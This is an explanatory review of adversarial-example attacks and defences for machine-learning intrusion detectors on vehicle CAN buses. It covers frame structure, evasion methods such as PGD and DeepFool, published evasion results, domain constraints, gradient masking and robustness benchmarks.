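# Adapting adversarial-robustness defences to intrusion detection on vehicle CAN buses

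## The CAN bus, its intrusion detectors and adversarial examples

The controller area network, or CAN bus, is the shared wire on which a car's control computers, called electronic control units (ECUs), broadcast short messages to one another. Bosch began work on it in 1983, and it is still the most widely deployed network inside production vehicles. A modern car may have as many as 70 ECUs. They run the engine, brakes, steering, airbags and much else, and depend on the bus for values such as wheel speed and pedal position. The designers assumed a closed network in which every device could trust the others. Cars now have Bluetooth, cellular links and diagnostic ports, and an attacker who reaches the bus through any of them can send messages that other ECUs will act on.

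One response is the intrusion detector, a program that labels bus traffic as normal or malicious. Researchers have published a growing number of these detectors since about 2014, and many recent ones use machine learning. A small, well-chosen change to an input can make a machine-learning model misclassify it, a weakness that researchers first studied mainly in image classifiers. Such an input is called an adversarial example, and a model is robust to the extent that it still classifies these inputs correctly. Researchers have developed a range of defences for images, and later for network traffic, malware and tabular data. Adapting them to CAN detectors means dealing with messages that carry at most eight bytes, tight timing and the safety of the people in the vehicle.

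### Frames, broadcasting and priority

A CAN message is called a frame. Three of its fields matter for intrusion detection: the identifier (11 bits in the standard format, 29 in the extended format), the length code, and the payload, which holds up to eight bytes in classical CAN and up to 64 in the newer CAN FD. Most of the remaining bits mark where the frame starts and ends or let receivers catch transmission errors.

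A frame carries no destination and no proof of its sender. Every ECU on the bus receives every frame and uses the identifier to pick out the ones it needs. The manufacturer normally reserves each identifier for a single ECU, which sends frames with that identifier at a fixed interval. *A comprehensive guide to CAN IDS data and introduction of the ROAD dataset* (Verma, Bridges and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an engine computer that packs engine speed, vehicle speed and the odometer reading into one frame and sends it every 0.05 seconds. Each of these values is called a signal. Manufacturers keep the layout of the signals secret and change it from model to model, so most researchers see 64 bits without knowing which ones encode the speed.

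The identifier also determines a frame's priority. On the bus, a 0 overrides a 1. When two ECUs start sending at the same moment, each compares the bits it sends with those on the bus, and the one that sends a 1 but reads a 0 stops and tries again later. Because the identifier comes at the start of the frame, the frame with the lowest identifier wins and goes through undamaged. This makes CAN dependable for urgent messages, but it also lets a device that sends a stream of top-priority frames crowd out other traffic.

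The CAN protocol does not tie an identifier to the ECU that is supposed to use it. A compromised brake controller can send frames under the engine computer's identifier, and receivers cannot tell the difference. Verma and colleagues sort the resulting attacks into fabrication, in which the attacker adds forged frames to the genuine ones; suspension, in which the attacker silences an ECU; and masquerade, in which the attacker silences an ECU and then sends forged frames in its place at the normal rate. In the best-known demonstration, a masquerade attack in 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek interfered with the driving of a Jeep Cherokee over a wireless connection. Some protocols authenticate messages cryptographically, but they take up part of an already small payload.

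### What detectors measure and how they decide

A detector can use the timing and order of identifiers, the payloads, or both. Timing is a strong clue because the schedule is so regular. Extra frames shorten the gap between messages with the same identifier, and a silenced ECU's messages go missing. A careful masquerade does not disturb the schedule, so a timing detector will miss it. Only a detector that examines the payload, or the sender's electrical fingerprint as a few do, might catch it. Payload detectors are harder to build because the signal layout is secret, and they can miss frames replayed from earlier traffic, whose payloads are ordinary. Some detectors combine timing and payload. In *CANEDERLI*, Marchiori and Conti (2024) gave their models the payload bits and the interval since the last message with the same identifier.

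Detectors also differ in how they classify traffic. Some apply hand-written rules, such as checking that a given identifier always has the right payload length. Others learn from data, and among these, supervised classifiers train on labelled traffic. Marchiori and Conti trained three kinds of neural network to sort frames into normal traffic and three types of attack. Hossain and Moriano (2026), in *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, trained five classifiers: a single decision tree, three models that combine many trees (random forest, extra trees and XGBoost) and a small neural network. All five classified each frame using only that frame's payload bytes. Supervised classifiers need examples of attacks and work best on attacks that resemble those examples.

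The alternative is to train on normal traffic only and flag whatever does not fit. A predictor forecasts the next frame from the preceding ones. An autoencoder compresses a frame, or a window of frames, into a smaller representation and then tries to rebuild the original from it. Either way the model outputs an expected version x̂ of the input x, and the gap between them is the anomaly score, for instance the squared error

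s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

The detector labels x malicious if s(x) > τ and normal otherwise. The designer sets the threshold τ from the scores of a separate set of recorded normal traffic. If τ is the 99.9th percentile of those scores, roughly one normal input in a thousand will raise a false alarm, provided that traffic on the road resembles the recorded traffic. Lowering τ catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms.

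How much the choice of model matters depends heavily on the attack. Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, compared six threshold-based payload detectors before testing them against adversarial manipulation. When an attacker replaced an ECU's frames with a recording of that ECU's earlier traffic, an autoencoder that handled one frame at a time caught almost nothing. CANdito, an autoencoder that reconstructs a window of 40 frames, caught 36%, and the four predictors caught between 21% and 27%. On forged gear and engine-speed readings from another dataset, all six caught every malicious frame. Robustness figures therefore have to be read against these uneven baselines.

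### Making adversarial examples

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, a 2014 paper on image classifiers, introduced the simplest way to make an adversarial example, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, y its correct label and θ the model's parameters. J is the loss, which training reduces and which grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓJ is the rate at which the loss changes as each component of x increases. The method uses only the gradient's sign and moves every component by the same amount ε, up where that raises the loss and down where it does not. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the test allows. In the paper's main illustration, a change too small for a person to notice altered the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph. In another test, a neural network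 misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

The formula follows from treating the loss as linear near x. For a small change η,

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η · ∇ₓJ

If no component of η may exceed ε in size, the right-hand side is largest when each component equals ε times the sign of its gradient. The loss then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. That sum has one term for each component of the input. An image can have more than a hundred thousand components, so changes too small to see add up. For a detector that takes in eight payload bytes, the sum has only eight terms, which leaves an attacker much less room, other things being equal. CAN detectors are still vulnerable, though, and Hossain and Moriano report significant increases in missed attacks for every detector they tested.

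Later methods take more care over the same step:

- The basic iterative method (BIM), from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), repeats the fast gradient step with a small step size and clips the result each time so that it stays within the budget.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) also takes repeated small steps, but it starts from a random point inside the budget and projects the input back whenever a step would leave it.
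- DeepFool treats the model as linear around the current input, takes the shortest step that would cross the boundary between labels, and repeats until the label changes.

PGD has become the standard test for defences, as *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) notes, because it finds failures that single-step attacks miss. In several of Hossain and Moriano's scenarios on CAN data, the tree-based detectors missed almost no malicious frames under FGSM and BIM but more than half under PGD, so passing a test against FGSM alone is weak evidence that a defence is robust.

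An attacker on the bus can alter malicious traffic so that the detector labels it normal, which is called an evasion attack. The attacker can also alter normal traffic so that the detector raises an alarm, which could reduce a driver's or manufacturer's trust in the detector. Threshold detectors have no labels and hence no classification loss, so Longari and colleagues used the gradient of the anomaly score and tried to lower the score below the threshold τ.

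### How much the attacker knows

All of these methods need the model's gradient, which someone attacking a real car is unlikely to have. Attackers usually get around this by training a surrogate model and using it to craft examples against the detector. This works to the extent that examples made on one model also fool another, a tendency known as attack transferability. Surrogates also help with decision trees, which have no useful gradient, so Hossain and Moriano made their examples on a neural network and then ran them against the tree-based detectors.

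Papers describe the attacker's knowledge as white-box, grey-box or black-box, but they define these terms differently. For Longari and colleagues, a white-box attacker has the detector's architecture, parameters and training data. A grey-box attacker has the training data but not the model, and a black-box attacker has neither and trains a surrogate on data from a similar car. Marchiori and Conti use grey-box for an attacker who has either the target vehicle's data or the target model. An attacker with a full copy of the detector but no traffic from the car would therefore be grey-box in their paper but fit none of Longari and colleagues' categories.

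The experiments behind the "black-box" and "white-box" labels also vary. Longari and colleagues simulated the black-box case by splitting one dataset between the detector and the surrogate. Both models therefore learned from the same car, which favours the attacker. Hossain and Moriano assume white-box knowledge, but they tested their tree-based detectors only on adversarial examples made on a different model, and an attacker working on the trees directly might do better. It is safer to compare results by what the attacker had access to than by label.

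### Counting errors

Let TP be the number of malicious frames that the detector labels malicious and FN the number it labels normal, which are the missed attacks. Let TN be the number of normal frames it labels normal and FP the number it labels malicious, which are the false alarms. Then:

- false-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- missed-attack rate = FN / (FN + TP)
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)
- Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

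F1 combines the share of alarms that are genuine with the share of attacks that the detector catches, and runs from 0 to 1. MCC runs from −1 (total disagreement with the true labels) to 1 (total agreement), and a score of 0 is no better than chance.

Malicious frames are usually a small minority, which makes some obvious measures useless. Hossain and Moriano's test set had 465,453 frames, of which 14,899 (3.2%) were malicious. Their decision tree raised 941 false alarms and missed 1,668 malicious frames, while their neural network raised 384 false alarms and missed 3,781. The table gives the measures calculated from those counts, along with those for a hypothetical detector that labels every frame normal.

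| Detector | False-alarm rate | Missed-attack rate | Accuracy | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.21% | 11.2% | 99.4% | 0.910 | 0.908 |
| Neural network | 0.09% | 25.4% | 99.1% | 0.842 | 0.845 |
| Labels everything normal | 0% | 100% | 96.8% | 0 | 0 (by convention) |

Accuracy, the share of all frames labelled correctly, is nearly the same for the two real detectors, although the neural network misses more than twice as many attacks. A detector that never flags an attack still scores 96.8%. F1 is a better measure, but it depends on which class counts as positive. The same decision tree scores 0.997 instead of 0.910 when normal traffic is the positive class, so an F1 figure means little unless the paper states how it was computed. MCC is the same whichever class is positive.

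Clean performance means these measures on traffic that nobody has altered to fool the detector, and robust performance means the same measures on adversarial examples of a stated kind. Many papers instead report an attack success rate, the share of altered inputs that the detector gets wrong. Hossain and Moriano define this rate for malicious frames as the missed-attack rate on altered frames. It includes frames that the detector would have missed without the alteration, so it is meaningful only alongside the clean missed-attack rate.

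### Public datasets

Most of the published work on fooling CAN detectors, and on defending them, draws on a handful of public recordings. Four come up repeatedly.

| Dataset | Vehicles | Size | Attack types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 3 cars (Hyundai Sonata, Kia Soul, Chevrolet Spark) | 12 minutes | Flooding, fuzzing (random frames), malfunction (forged payloads on chosen identifiers) |
| Car-Hacking | 1 car (Hyundai Sonata) | 7 h 38 min, including long gaps with no messages | Flooding, fuzzing, forged gear reading, forged engine-speed reading |
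| ReCAN | 2 cars, 3 trucks | About 36 million frames | None |
| ROAD | 1 car (make undisclosed) | 3 h 27 min | Fuzzing, forged values on single signals, accelerator attacks, simulated masquerades |

The Hacking and Countermeasures Research Lab (HCRL), a Korean group, released the first two. According to its page, the *Survival Analysis Dataset for automobile IDS* contains short bursts of injected frames separated by normal driving. HCRL's *car hacking dataset* has 300 intrusions in each of its attack recordings and seems to be the most widely used of all, though Verma and colleagues consider it a poor choice even for testing simple detectors. Its total length is misleading because the four attack recordings include silent stretches. Cutting the recordings before those stretches, as Verma and colleagues advise, leaves about two hours and 25 minutes.

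*ReCAN* (Zago, Longari and colleagues, 2020) provides recordings of ordinary driving, both raw and decoded, to help researchers decode signals. Testing a detector on it requires adding simulated attacks, as Longari and colleagues did. For ROAD, Verma and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States ran attacks on a car on a dynamometer (a rolling road) and checked the physical effect of each one. They made the masquerade attacks afterwards by deleting the genuine frames from recordings of fabrication attacks. The more recent *CAN-MIRGU* (Rajapaksha, Madzudzo and colleagues, 2024) contains physically verified attacks on a car with autonomous driving functions, recorded while it was moving in real traffic conditions.

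## Which altered messages count as an attack on a vehicle

Every defence against adversarial examples depends on a decision about which changes an attacker can make. Training a detector on altered frames requires choosing which alterations to generate, and reporting robust performance requires stating which alterations the detector faced. For an input x, let C(x) be the set of all altered versions x′ that the attacker can use. A model is robust at x if it labels every member of C(x) correctly.

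Work on images usually defines this set with a single number, the perturbation budget:

C(x) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every component i }

A budget of a few steps per pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255, keeps an image looking the same to a person, so its correct label cannot change. Each pixel can also move independently within the budget, so a method such as PGD can search the allowed images with simple arithmetic. With CAN frames, a small change does not guarantee that the correct label stays the same, and the allowed changes are harder to search.

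### Why a numerical budget does not fit a frame

Each field in a frame has a fixed job, and some fields look like numbers but aren't quantities. The identifier is a name, so adding one to it produces the name of a different message, or a name that no ECU in the car recognises. Hossain and Moriano kept the identifier and the length code fixed in their tests, because ECUs accept only the identifiers that the manufacturer configured, and firmware and hardware determine the length. Researchers call these limits domain constraints, meaning rules that an altered input must obey to be possible in the real system.

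Longari and colleagues did not have the manufacturer's signal layout for the payload, so they inferred one from how often each bit changed in normal traffic. They sorted the bits into constants, physical values, single-bit flags, counters that go up by one with each frame, and checksums, which let a receiver check the message for errors. These parts depend on one another, so a new speed value, for example, will generally not match the old checksum.

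The values also differ in type. Payload bytes are whole numbers, flags are 0 or 1, and the interval between two frames is a decimal number of seconds. Gradient methods produce fractional changes, which a payload cannot carry. Longari and colleagues rounded the result after every step to a value the signal's bits could represent, and they note that this rounding can stop the search from converging.

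The hardest difference to work around is that CAN frames have no equivalent of two images looking the same. Numerical distance is a poor substitute. The bytes 127 and 128 differ by one, but all eight of their bits differ, so if the byte holds eight on/off flags, a step of one reverses every flag. If a speed reading takes up two bytes, a step of one in the low byte changes the reading by one unit, while the same step in the high byte changes it by 256. Hamming distance, the number of changed bits, doesn't reflect the size of a numerical change. Flipping the highest bit of a byte changes its value by 128 and flipping the lowest changes it by 1, but both count as one changed bit.

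Altering a frame can also make its label wrong. A slightly altered photograph of a stop sign still shows a stop sign, but a forged frame is malicious because of what it makes the car do, and a small change to the payload can remove that effect. If the altered frame is identical to the one the genuine ECU would have sent, it does no harm, but it will still be labelled malicious in a test and counted as a missed attack.

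### Changing the features and changing the real object

Malware researchers faced this difficulty earlier, because programs differ from images even more than CAN frames do. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi et al., 2019) distinguishes the problem space, which contains real objects such as Android apps, PDF files or images, from the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers that a model takes as input. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into its list, x = φ(z).

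A feature-space attack looks for a change δ that makes the model misclassify x + δ. A problem-space attack looks for a series of real modifications T that makes the model misclassify φ(T(z)), where the modified object T(z) must still work. Going from x + δ back to a real object is the difficult step. DREBIN, the Android malware classifier that Pierazzi and colleagues attacked, has features that record whether an app contains particular permissions, web addresses or components. Switching on one of these features means adding real code to the app. That code needs valid parameters and imports, which can switch on further features that the attacker did not ask for. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features, η, and the object that the attacker can actually build has the features

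φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

The extra term does not follow the gradient, so it may help the attacker or hurt.

They sort the constraints on a real attack into four kinds. Their examples come from images, text, documents and software, and the last column of the table extends the scheme to the CAN bus.

| Constraint | Images | Android apps | CAN frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can change | Any pixel, from 0 to 255 | Code added to the app | Payloads of the frames the attacker sends |
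| What must stay the same | What the picture shows | The malicious function | The effect on the receiving ECU |
| What must look plausible | The picture as a whole | The app, on manual inspection | The frame's fit with the schedule and with related signals |
| Which simple checks it must survive | Compression, filtering | Removal of unused code | Rules on identifiers, lengths and timing |

Two theorems connect problem-space and feature-space attacks. A problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the matching feature-space constraints. A feature-space attack guarantees a problem-space attack only when the attacker can also make real modifications that set the features to any permitted value. Images nearly meet this condition, since an attacker can change any pixel without changing the others.

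Attacks are still possible under domain constraints. Pierazzi and colleagues copied working pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones while keeping the malicious function intact. Using a dataset of about 170,000 apps, they evaded both the malware detector DREBIN and a version that other researchers had hardened against evasion, taking a few minutes per app on average. They also argue that a cap on the size of the feature change, the counterpart of ε, matters less once the attacker is modifying real programs.

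A CAN payload falls somewhere between an image and an app in how hard it is to turn altered features back into a real input. When a detector takes the eight payload bytes as eight numbers, this is trivial, because every list of eight whole numbers from 0 to 255 corresponds to exactly one payload. It becomes harder when the detector also uses timing or a window of frames. Sending one frame late lengthens the gap before it and shortens the gap after it, which is a side effect in the sense above. Longari and colleagues point out a similar effect in predictors, where a frame that has evaded the detector joins the sliding window and influences how the detector classifies later frames.

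The CAN bus is difficult because of the requirement in the second row of the table, that the altered frame must still have the effect on the car that the attacker wanted. A researcher who has a recording but no signal layout cannot directly check this.

### Gradient attacks on six payload detectors

A group at the Politecnico di Milano has done the longest-running work on evading CAN detectors. In 2023, Longari, Noseda and colleagues used a greedy search and a surrogate model to alter attack payloads, and measured the changes by Hamming distance. In 2024, Cerracchio, Longari and colleagues applied gradient methods from image research, for attackers with full or partial knowledge of the detector. In 2025, Longari and colleagues criticised Hamming distance for missing changes in meaning. They also reran the 2024 experiments on split data, which let them include a black-box attacker, and added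 a second dataset.

They did not set a fixed budget. For each malicious input x, the search looks for the smallest change that evades the detector:

minimise δ(x′, x) subject to F(x′) = 0 and x′ ∈ D

Here δ measures the size of the change, F(x′) = 0 means that the detector labels x′ normal, and D is the set of inputs that satisfy the domain constraints. Each signal must stay within its range and take a value that its bits can represent. When a window contains both malicious and genuine frames, only the malicious frames may change, because the attacker does not control the genuine ones. The detectors use only physical values and flags, so the search does not include counters or checksums.

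They altered seven kinds of attack. Five were simulated and added to the ReCAN recordings: random payloads, one signal drifting to an arbitrary value, one signal drifting to zero, and replays of earlier traffic, either added to the genuine frames or replacing them. The other two, forged gear and engine-speed readings, came from the Car-Hacking dataset. The table gives the average loss of detection, in percentage points, across all the attacks and the six detectors. Two of the methods are variants of BIM.

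| Method | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM with shrinking steps | 7.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| BIM with Euclidean steps | 20.1 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| DeepFool | 30.9 | 10.4 | 10.4 |

Under DeepFool, an attacker with access to the detector did about three times as much damage as one who had to use a surrogate. Having the detector's own training data, the grey-box case, brought almost no advantage over having similar data, perhaps because both datasets came from the same car. Relying on the smaller damage figures from surrogate attacks would be risky for a defender. Pierazzi and colleagues assume an attacker with full knowledge, following the principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on secrecy. If a manufacturer installs the same detector in every car of a model, someone who extracts it from one car has white-box knowledge of the detector in all of them.

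These averages also hide a floor effect. The detectors already missed most frames of the replay attack that replaced genuine frames, so their detection rate on that attack could not fall much further.

CANdito, the window-based autoencoder, had the smallest drop in detection rate. Its average across the seven attacks fell from about 76% on unaltered attacks to 71% under white-box attack, averaged over the three methods. The four predictors fell from around 70% to between 45% and 49%. Longari and colleagues found that predictors give a lot of weight to the most recent frames, so the search could often succeed by pushing a signal towards the last value received. They did not see this in CanDito, and attributed the difference to its architecture.

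Two details weaken CANdito's result. When the search ran directly against CANdito on the ReCAN attacks, the average alteration never exceeded about 2% of a signal's range, but the averages don't show whether CANdito resisted or the search stalled. On the Car-Hacking data, Longari and colleagues write that no surrogate evaded CANdito, but they also report one grey-box case, for the forged gear reading, in which CANdito's detection rate dropped by 86 points.

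Some alterations made attacks easier to detect, mainly when the researchers crafted examples on an autoencoder and tried them on a predictor. It also happened when the search altered replayed traffic, because a replayed frame is a copy of a genuine one and changing it can produce a frame that is new to the detector. The largest rises came in the attack that drives one signal to zero. With CANdito as the surrogate, detection by the four predictors rose by about 12 to 17 points even where the average alteration rounded to zero. Such a small change seems unlikely to explain such a large rise, and a possible cause is a mismatch between the two sets of attacks being compared. If so, the grey-box averages understate how much the alterations reduce detection.

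The size of an alteration was a poor guide to whether the attack survived it. In the random-payload attack, DeepFool changed the most altered signal in each frame by an average of 70% to 79% of its range when it worked against a predictor. That hardly matters to an attacker who is sending random values anyway. The changes in the drifting-signal attacks were much smaller, but they could defeat the attack's purpose. Longari and colleagues plotted altered signals next to the original attack and the normal traffic, and in several cases the altered signal followed the values that the silenced ECU would have sent. The detector missed these signals because they were close to normal. The researchers describe the result as almost identical to carrying out no attack.

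Some of the other plots show sequences that kept the attacker's intended shape and evaded the detector throughout, while others show the search failing on part or all of the sequence. The comparison is by eye and uses selected examples, with no count of how many evasions fell into each group, so we cannot tell how much of the 31-point loss came from attacks that would still have worked.

The search is also too slow for the bus, because it must query a model many times for each frame. Longari and colleagues tested whether sequences computed in advance would still evade the detector later in the traffic. This often worked for two of the twelve identifiers they studied, whose signals change slowly. It rarely worked for the other ten, because the surrounding traffic was seldom close enough to the traffic the sequence was computed for.

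All of this work used recorded data. Longari and colleagues call the lack of a test vehicle their most important limitation, since injected frames could change how a real vehicle and its bus behave.

### Payload changes on the ROAD recordings

To attack their five supervised classifiers, Hossain and Moriano altered the payload bytes directly, without trying to infer signals, and limited each byte to a small change in either direction. After every step they clipped the bytes to the range 0 to 255 and converted them back to whole numbers. They discarded any frame that broke the protocol rules. Unlike Longari and colleagues, they also altered normal frames, to see whether an attacker could provoke false alarms.

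The share of altered normal frames falsely labelled malicious never exceeded 1.8% for any model, method or attack recording, and was usually well below 1%.

The results were different for missed attacks. The table shows the percentage of malicious frames that each model missed, first unaltered and then altered with PGD at the larger of the two budgets. The figures for unaltered frames come from the published counts for whole recordings.

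| Attack | Decision tree | Random forest | Extra trees | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random frames | 0 → 31 | 0 → 33 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 51 | 2 → 4 |
| Forged speed reading | 3 → 45 | 3 → 53 | 3 → 19 | 3 → 50 | 25 → 21 |
| Reverse light off | 43 → 95 | 44 → 99.7 | 43 → 99.7 | 43 → 99 | 63 → 86 |
| Reverse light on | 2 → 95 | 2 → 93 | 2 → 50 | 2 → 93 | 11 → 46 |

Hossain and Moriano conclude that extra trees held up best. Among the tree-based models, this is true for three of the four attacks in the table. They report that its missed-attack rate was generally below 60%, but it missed 99.7% of altered frames in the reverse-light-off recording, as many as the random forest did.

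The comparison with the neural network is less clear. The network missed more attacks than extra trees before any alteration, but fewer after it in both reverse-light recordings. In the first two recordings, PGD barely increased the network's misses, even though the researchers had made the examples on a neural network and only reused them on the trees. The drop from 25% to 21% probably reflects the smaller set of frames that remained valid. An attack normally works best on the kind of model that produced it. When it does more harm to another kind, a likely explanation is that the search against the network was weak, in which case the network's figures make it look more robust than it is.

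The table leaves out two recordings because hardly any altered frames survived the constraints. In one, the attack forges a maximum engine-coolant temperature. Hossain and Moriano report that the network missed every altered malicious frame there, and they cite this as a catastrophic failure. Their counts imply that there were only six such frames, out of 88 malicious frames in the recording, and the network had already missed all 88 without any alteration. The result is therefore little evidence about the effect of adversarial examples. In the other recording, the attack forges a set of related signals. No valid altered frame reached the detectors, so the lack of missed attacks is not evidence of robustness, and Hossain and Moriano do not present it as such.

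The budget keeps the numerical changes small, but they state explicitly that they do not claim an altered frame keeps its meaning or physical effect. Verma and colleagues had checked the original ROAD attacks on a real car, but that check does not cover the altered versions. After alteration, a frame that forced the speedometer to its maximum may produce a slightly lower reading, or a very different one if the change falls in a high-order byte. The frame may also contain a counter or checksum that the ECU would reject, since all eight bytes were open to change.

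### Choosing the set of changes to defend against

R(x) is the set of altered versions of an attack x that would still work on a real car. Nobody knows this set exactly, so a defender has to approximate it with a set C(x) that a computer can search.

If C(x) is too loose, it includes frames that no attacker could use. This is the safer error for a claim of robustness, because a detector with no failures in a set that covers every real attack also has no failures against the real attacks, by the first of Pierazzi and colleagues' theorems. But a failure inside the set may be harmless, so a good detector can look bad. The 31-point loss in Longari and colleagues' white-box tests includes an unknown number of such failures.

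A loose definition of an attack does more harm in adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Some sequences evaded detection by returning to normal values. If a designer adds them to the training data with the label "malicious", the detector learns to raise alarms on payloads that genuine ECUs send all the time. A payload detector can't distinguish identical payloads, so it can catch the forged one only by flagging the genuine one as well. Longari and colleagues warn that adversarial training on CAN traffic could raise false alarms until the detector is practically unusable. They did not train a detector this way, so the size of the effect is unknown, but the reverted sequences show one way it could arise.

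If C(x) is too tight, it leaves out real attacks, and good results inside it don't show how well a defence handles those attacks. The small budget per byte is an example. In image research, the budget stands for what a person would fail to notice. No person inspects the bus frame by frame, and nothing in the protocol stops an attacker from changing a byte by 100 instead of 5. An attacker who controls an ECU can also change the timing of frames, add new ones or hold some back, but neither group let the search do any of this. Longari and colleagues left timing alone because attacks that change the frequency of messages are easy to detect, so a careful attacker would avoid them. That reasoning holds when a timing detector runs alongside the payload detector, but is less safe to assume without one.

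A limit ε on the change to each byte can allow a small numerical step that scrambles eight flags or cancels the attack, while excluding a large step that would leave the attack intact. Tuning ε does not solve this, because the change is still measured byte by byte. Limits on each signal, as in Longari and colleagues' study, are closer to what an ECU responds to. However, the study used an inferred signal layout, and its limits still allowed sequences that had reverted to normal. Manufacturers know the true layout and could state the limits precisely.

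## How to test whether a defence works

Deciding which altered frames an attacker could use settles what a defence has to withstand. Researchers then have to search that set for frames that fool the defended detector, and a poor search makes a defence look good. The usual measure in image classification, robust accuracy, is the share of inputs that the model labels correctly under every allowed change:

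robust accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ min { 1[F(x′) = yᵢ] : x′ ∈ C(xᵢ) }

Here n is the number of inputs, F is the model, and 1[F(x′) = yᵢ] is 1 if the model gives x′ the correct label yᵢ and 0 otherwise. A single misclassified x′ in C(xᵢ) makes the minimum 0. In practice an attack tries only some members of C(xᵢ), so the reported figure is an upper limit on the true one.

When a study runs several attacks, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend counting the model as fooled on an input if any of the attacks succeeds. Suppose one attack fools a model on 30 of 100 inputs and another fools it on 20 different ones. Reporting the stronger attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 70%, but an attacker who can use both reduces it to 50%.

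### Defences that hide the gradient

FGSM, PGD and DeepFool follow the model's gradient. A defence can stop them by making the gradient useless, without making the model harder to fool. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Suppose a detector rounds a value to the nearest whole number and then labels 0 normal and 1 malicious. Moving the input from 0.60 to 0.61 doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the input unchanged. Yet an input of 0.49 evades the detector, and an attacker could find it by trying a few values. Decision trees also have flat outputs between thresholds, so a gradient attack run directly on a tree-based CAN detector would fail whether or not the detector was robust.

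Athalye and colleagues describe three ways in which defences hide gradients, and a way around each:

- Some defences include a step such as rounding that has no useful gradient. The attacker runs the real step when computing the model's output, but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
- Others add randomness, so that the gradient differs from one run to the next. The attacker averages it over many runs.
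- Others pass the input through a long chain of computation in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or blows up. The attacker rewrites the problem in variables that avoid the chain.

They then examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on hidden gradients. The new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially, within the limits each defence's designers had set. The table shows three of them.

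| Defence | Accuracy its designers reported on altered images | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (each pixel becomes a string of ones and zeros), with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (a second model cleans the image first) | 46% | 9% |

Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training made the model less accurate under attack; adversarial training alone kept about 50% accuracy at the same budget. The model with the encoding had been trained on examples from a weak attack and did not learn to withstand strong ones. The two defences that did not hide gradients both used adversarial training, and the stronger one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

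Athalye and colleagues also list five signs that a defence may be hiding its gradients:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the model does better than one with access.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack does not.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

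Other researchers began to treat a defence as sound if it showed none of the signs on the list. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that this is a mistake, because some defences hide their gradients without showing all the signs. The list can help identify suspect defences, but showing none of the signs is only weak evidence that a defence works.

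One set of CAN results looks suspicious. When Hossain and Moriano attacked their neural network with FGSM and BIM, the larger budget caused no more missed attacks than the smaller one in any recording where altered malicious frames reached the detector. When a network is very confident in a correct answer, the gradient these attacks use can be so close to zero that the computer records it as zero, which may have happened here. Whatever the cause, a low miss rate under these two attacks, such as the network's 4% on random frames, is weak evidence of robustness.

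### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is final, using knowledge of how the defence works. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues write in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that almost no defences were tested this way in 2017, about a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by the time they were writing.

Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen of the recent defences they picked from three leading machine-learning conferences. In most cases accuracy fell to that of an undefended model. Nearly all of the original papers had reported adaptive attacks, but they often reused attacks that had broken an earlier defence, with little thought about the new one. In other papers the attack pursued a goal that did not match fooling the model, so even a perfect search could have failed. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. They mostly used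 plain gradient descent with a better-chosen goal, and they conclude that no fixed procedure can replace studying each defence.

Defences that detect and reject adversarial inputs have fared no better. According to the review in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Carlini and Wagner evaded ten such methods in 2017. The same review says that adversarial training withstands adaptive attacks, but lowers accuracy on clean inputs and does not protect against kinds of change left out of the training.

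### How image researchers measure robustness now

The field has since settled on a common test. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that runs every model against AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. It also restricts which models may enter, to keep out defences that only disable gradient attacks. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard with ordinary ones. As of mid-2026, the newest entry dated from 2024. The table shows the most robust model on three of RobustBench's four tracks, beside the most accurate ordinary model. CIFAR-100 has small photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger ones in 1,000.

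| Images | Largest change per pixel (of 255) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

Amini and colleagues built all three robust models in 2024. Part of the gap in clean accuracy comes from comparing different architectures. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the robust models' clean accuracy was on average 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet.

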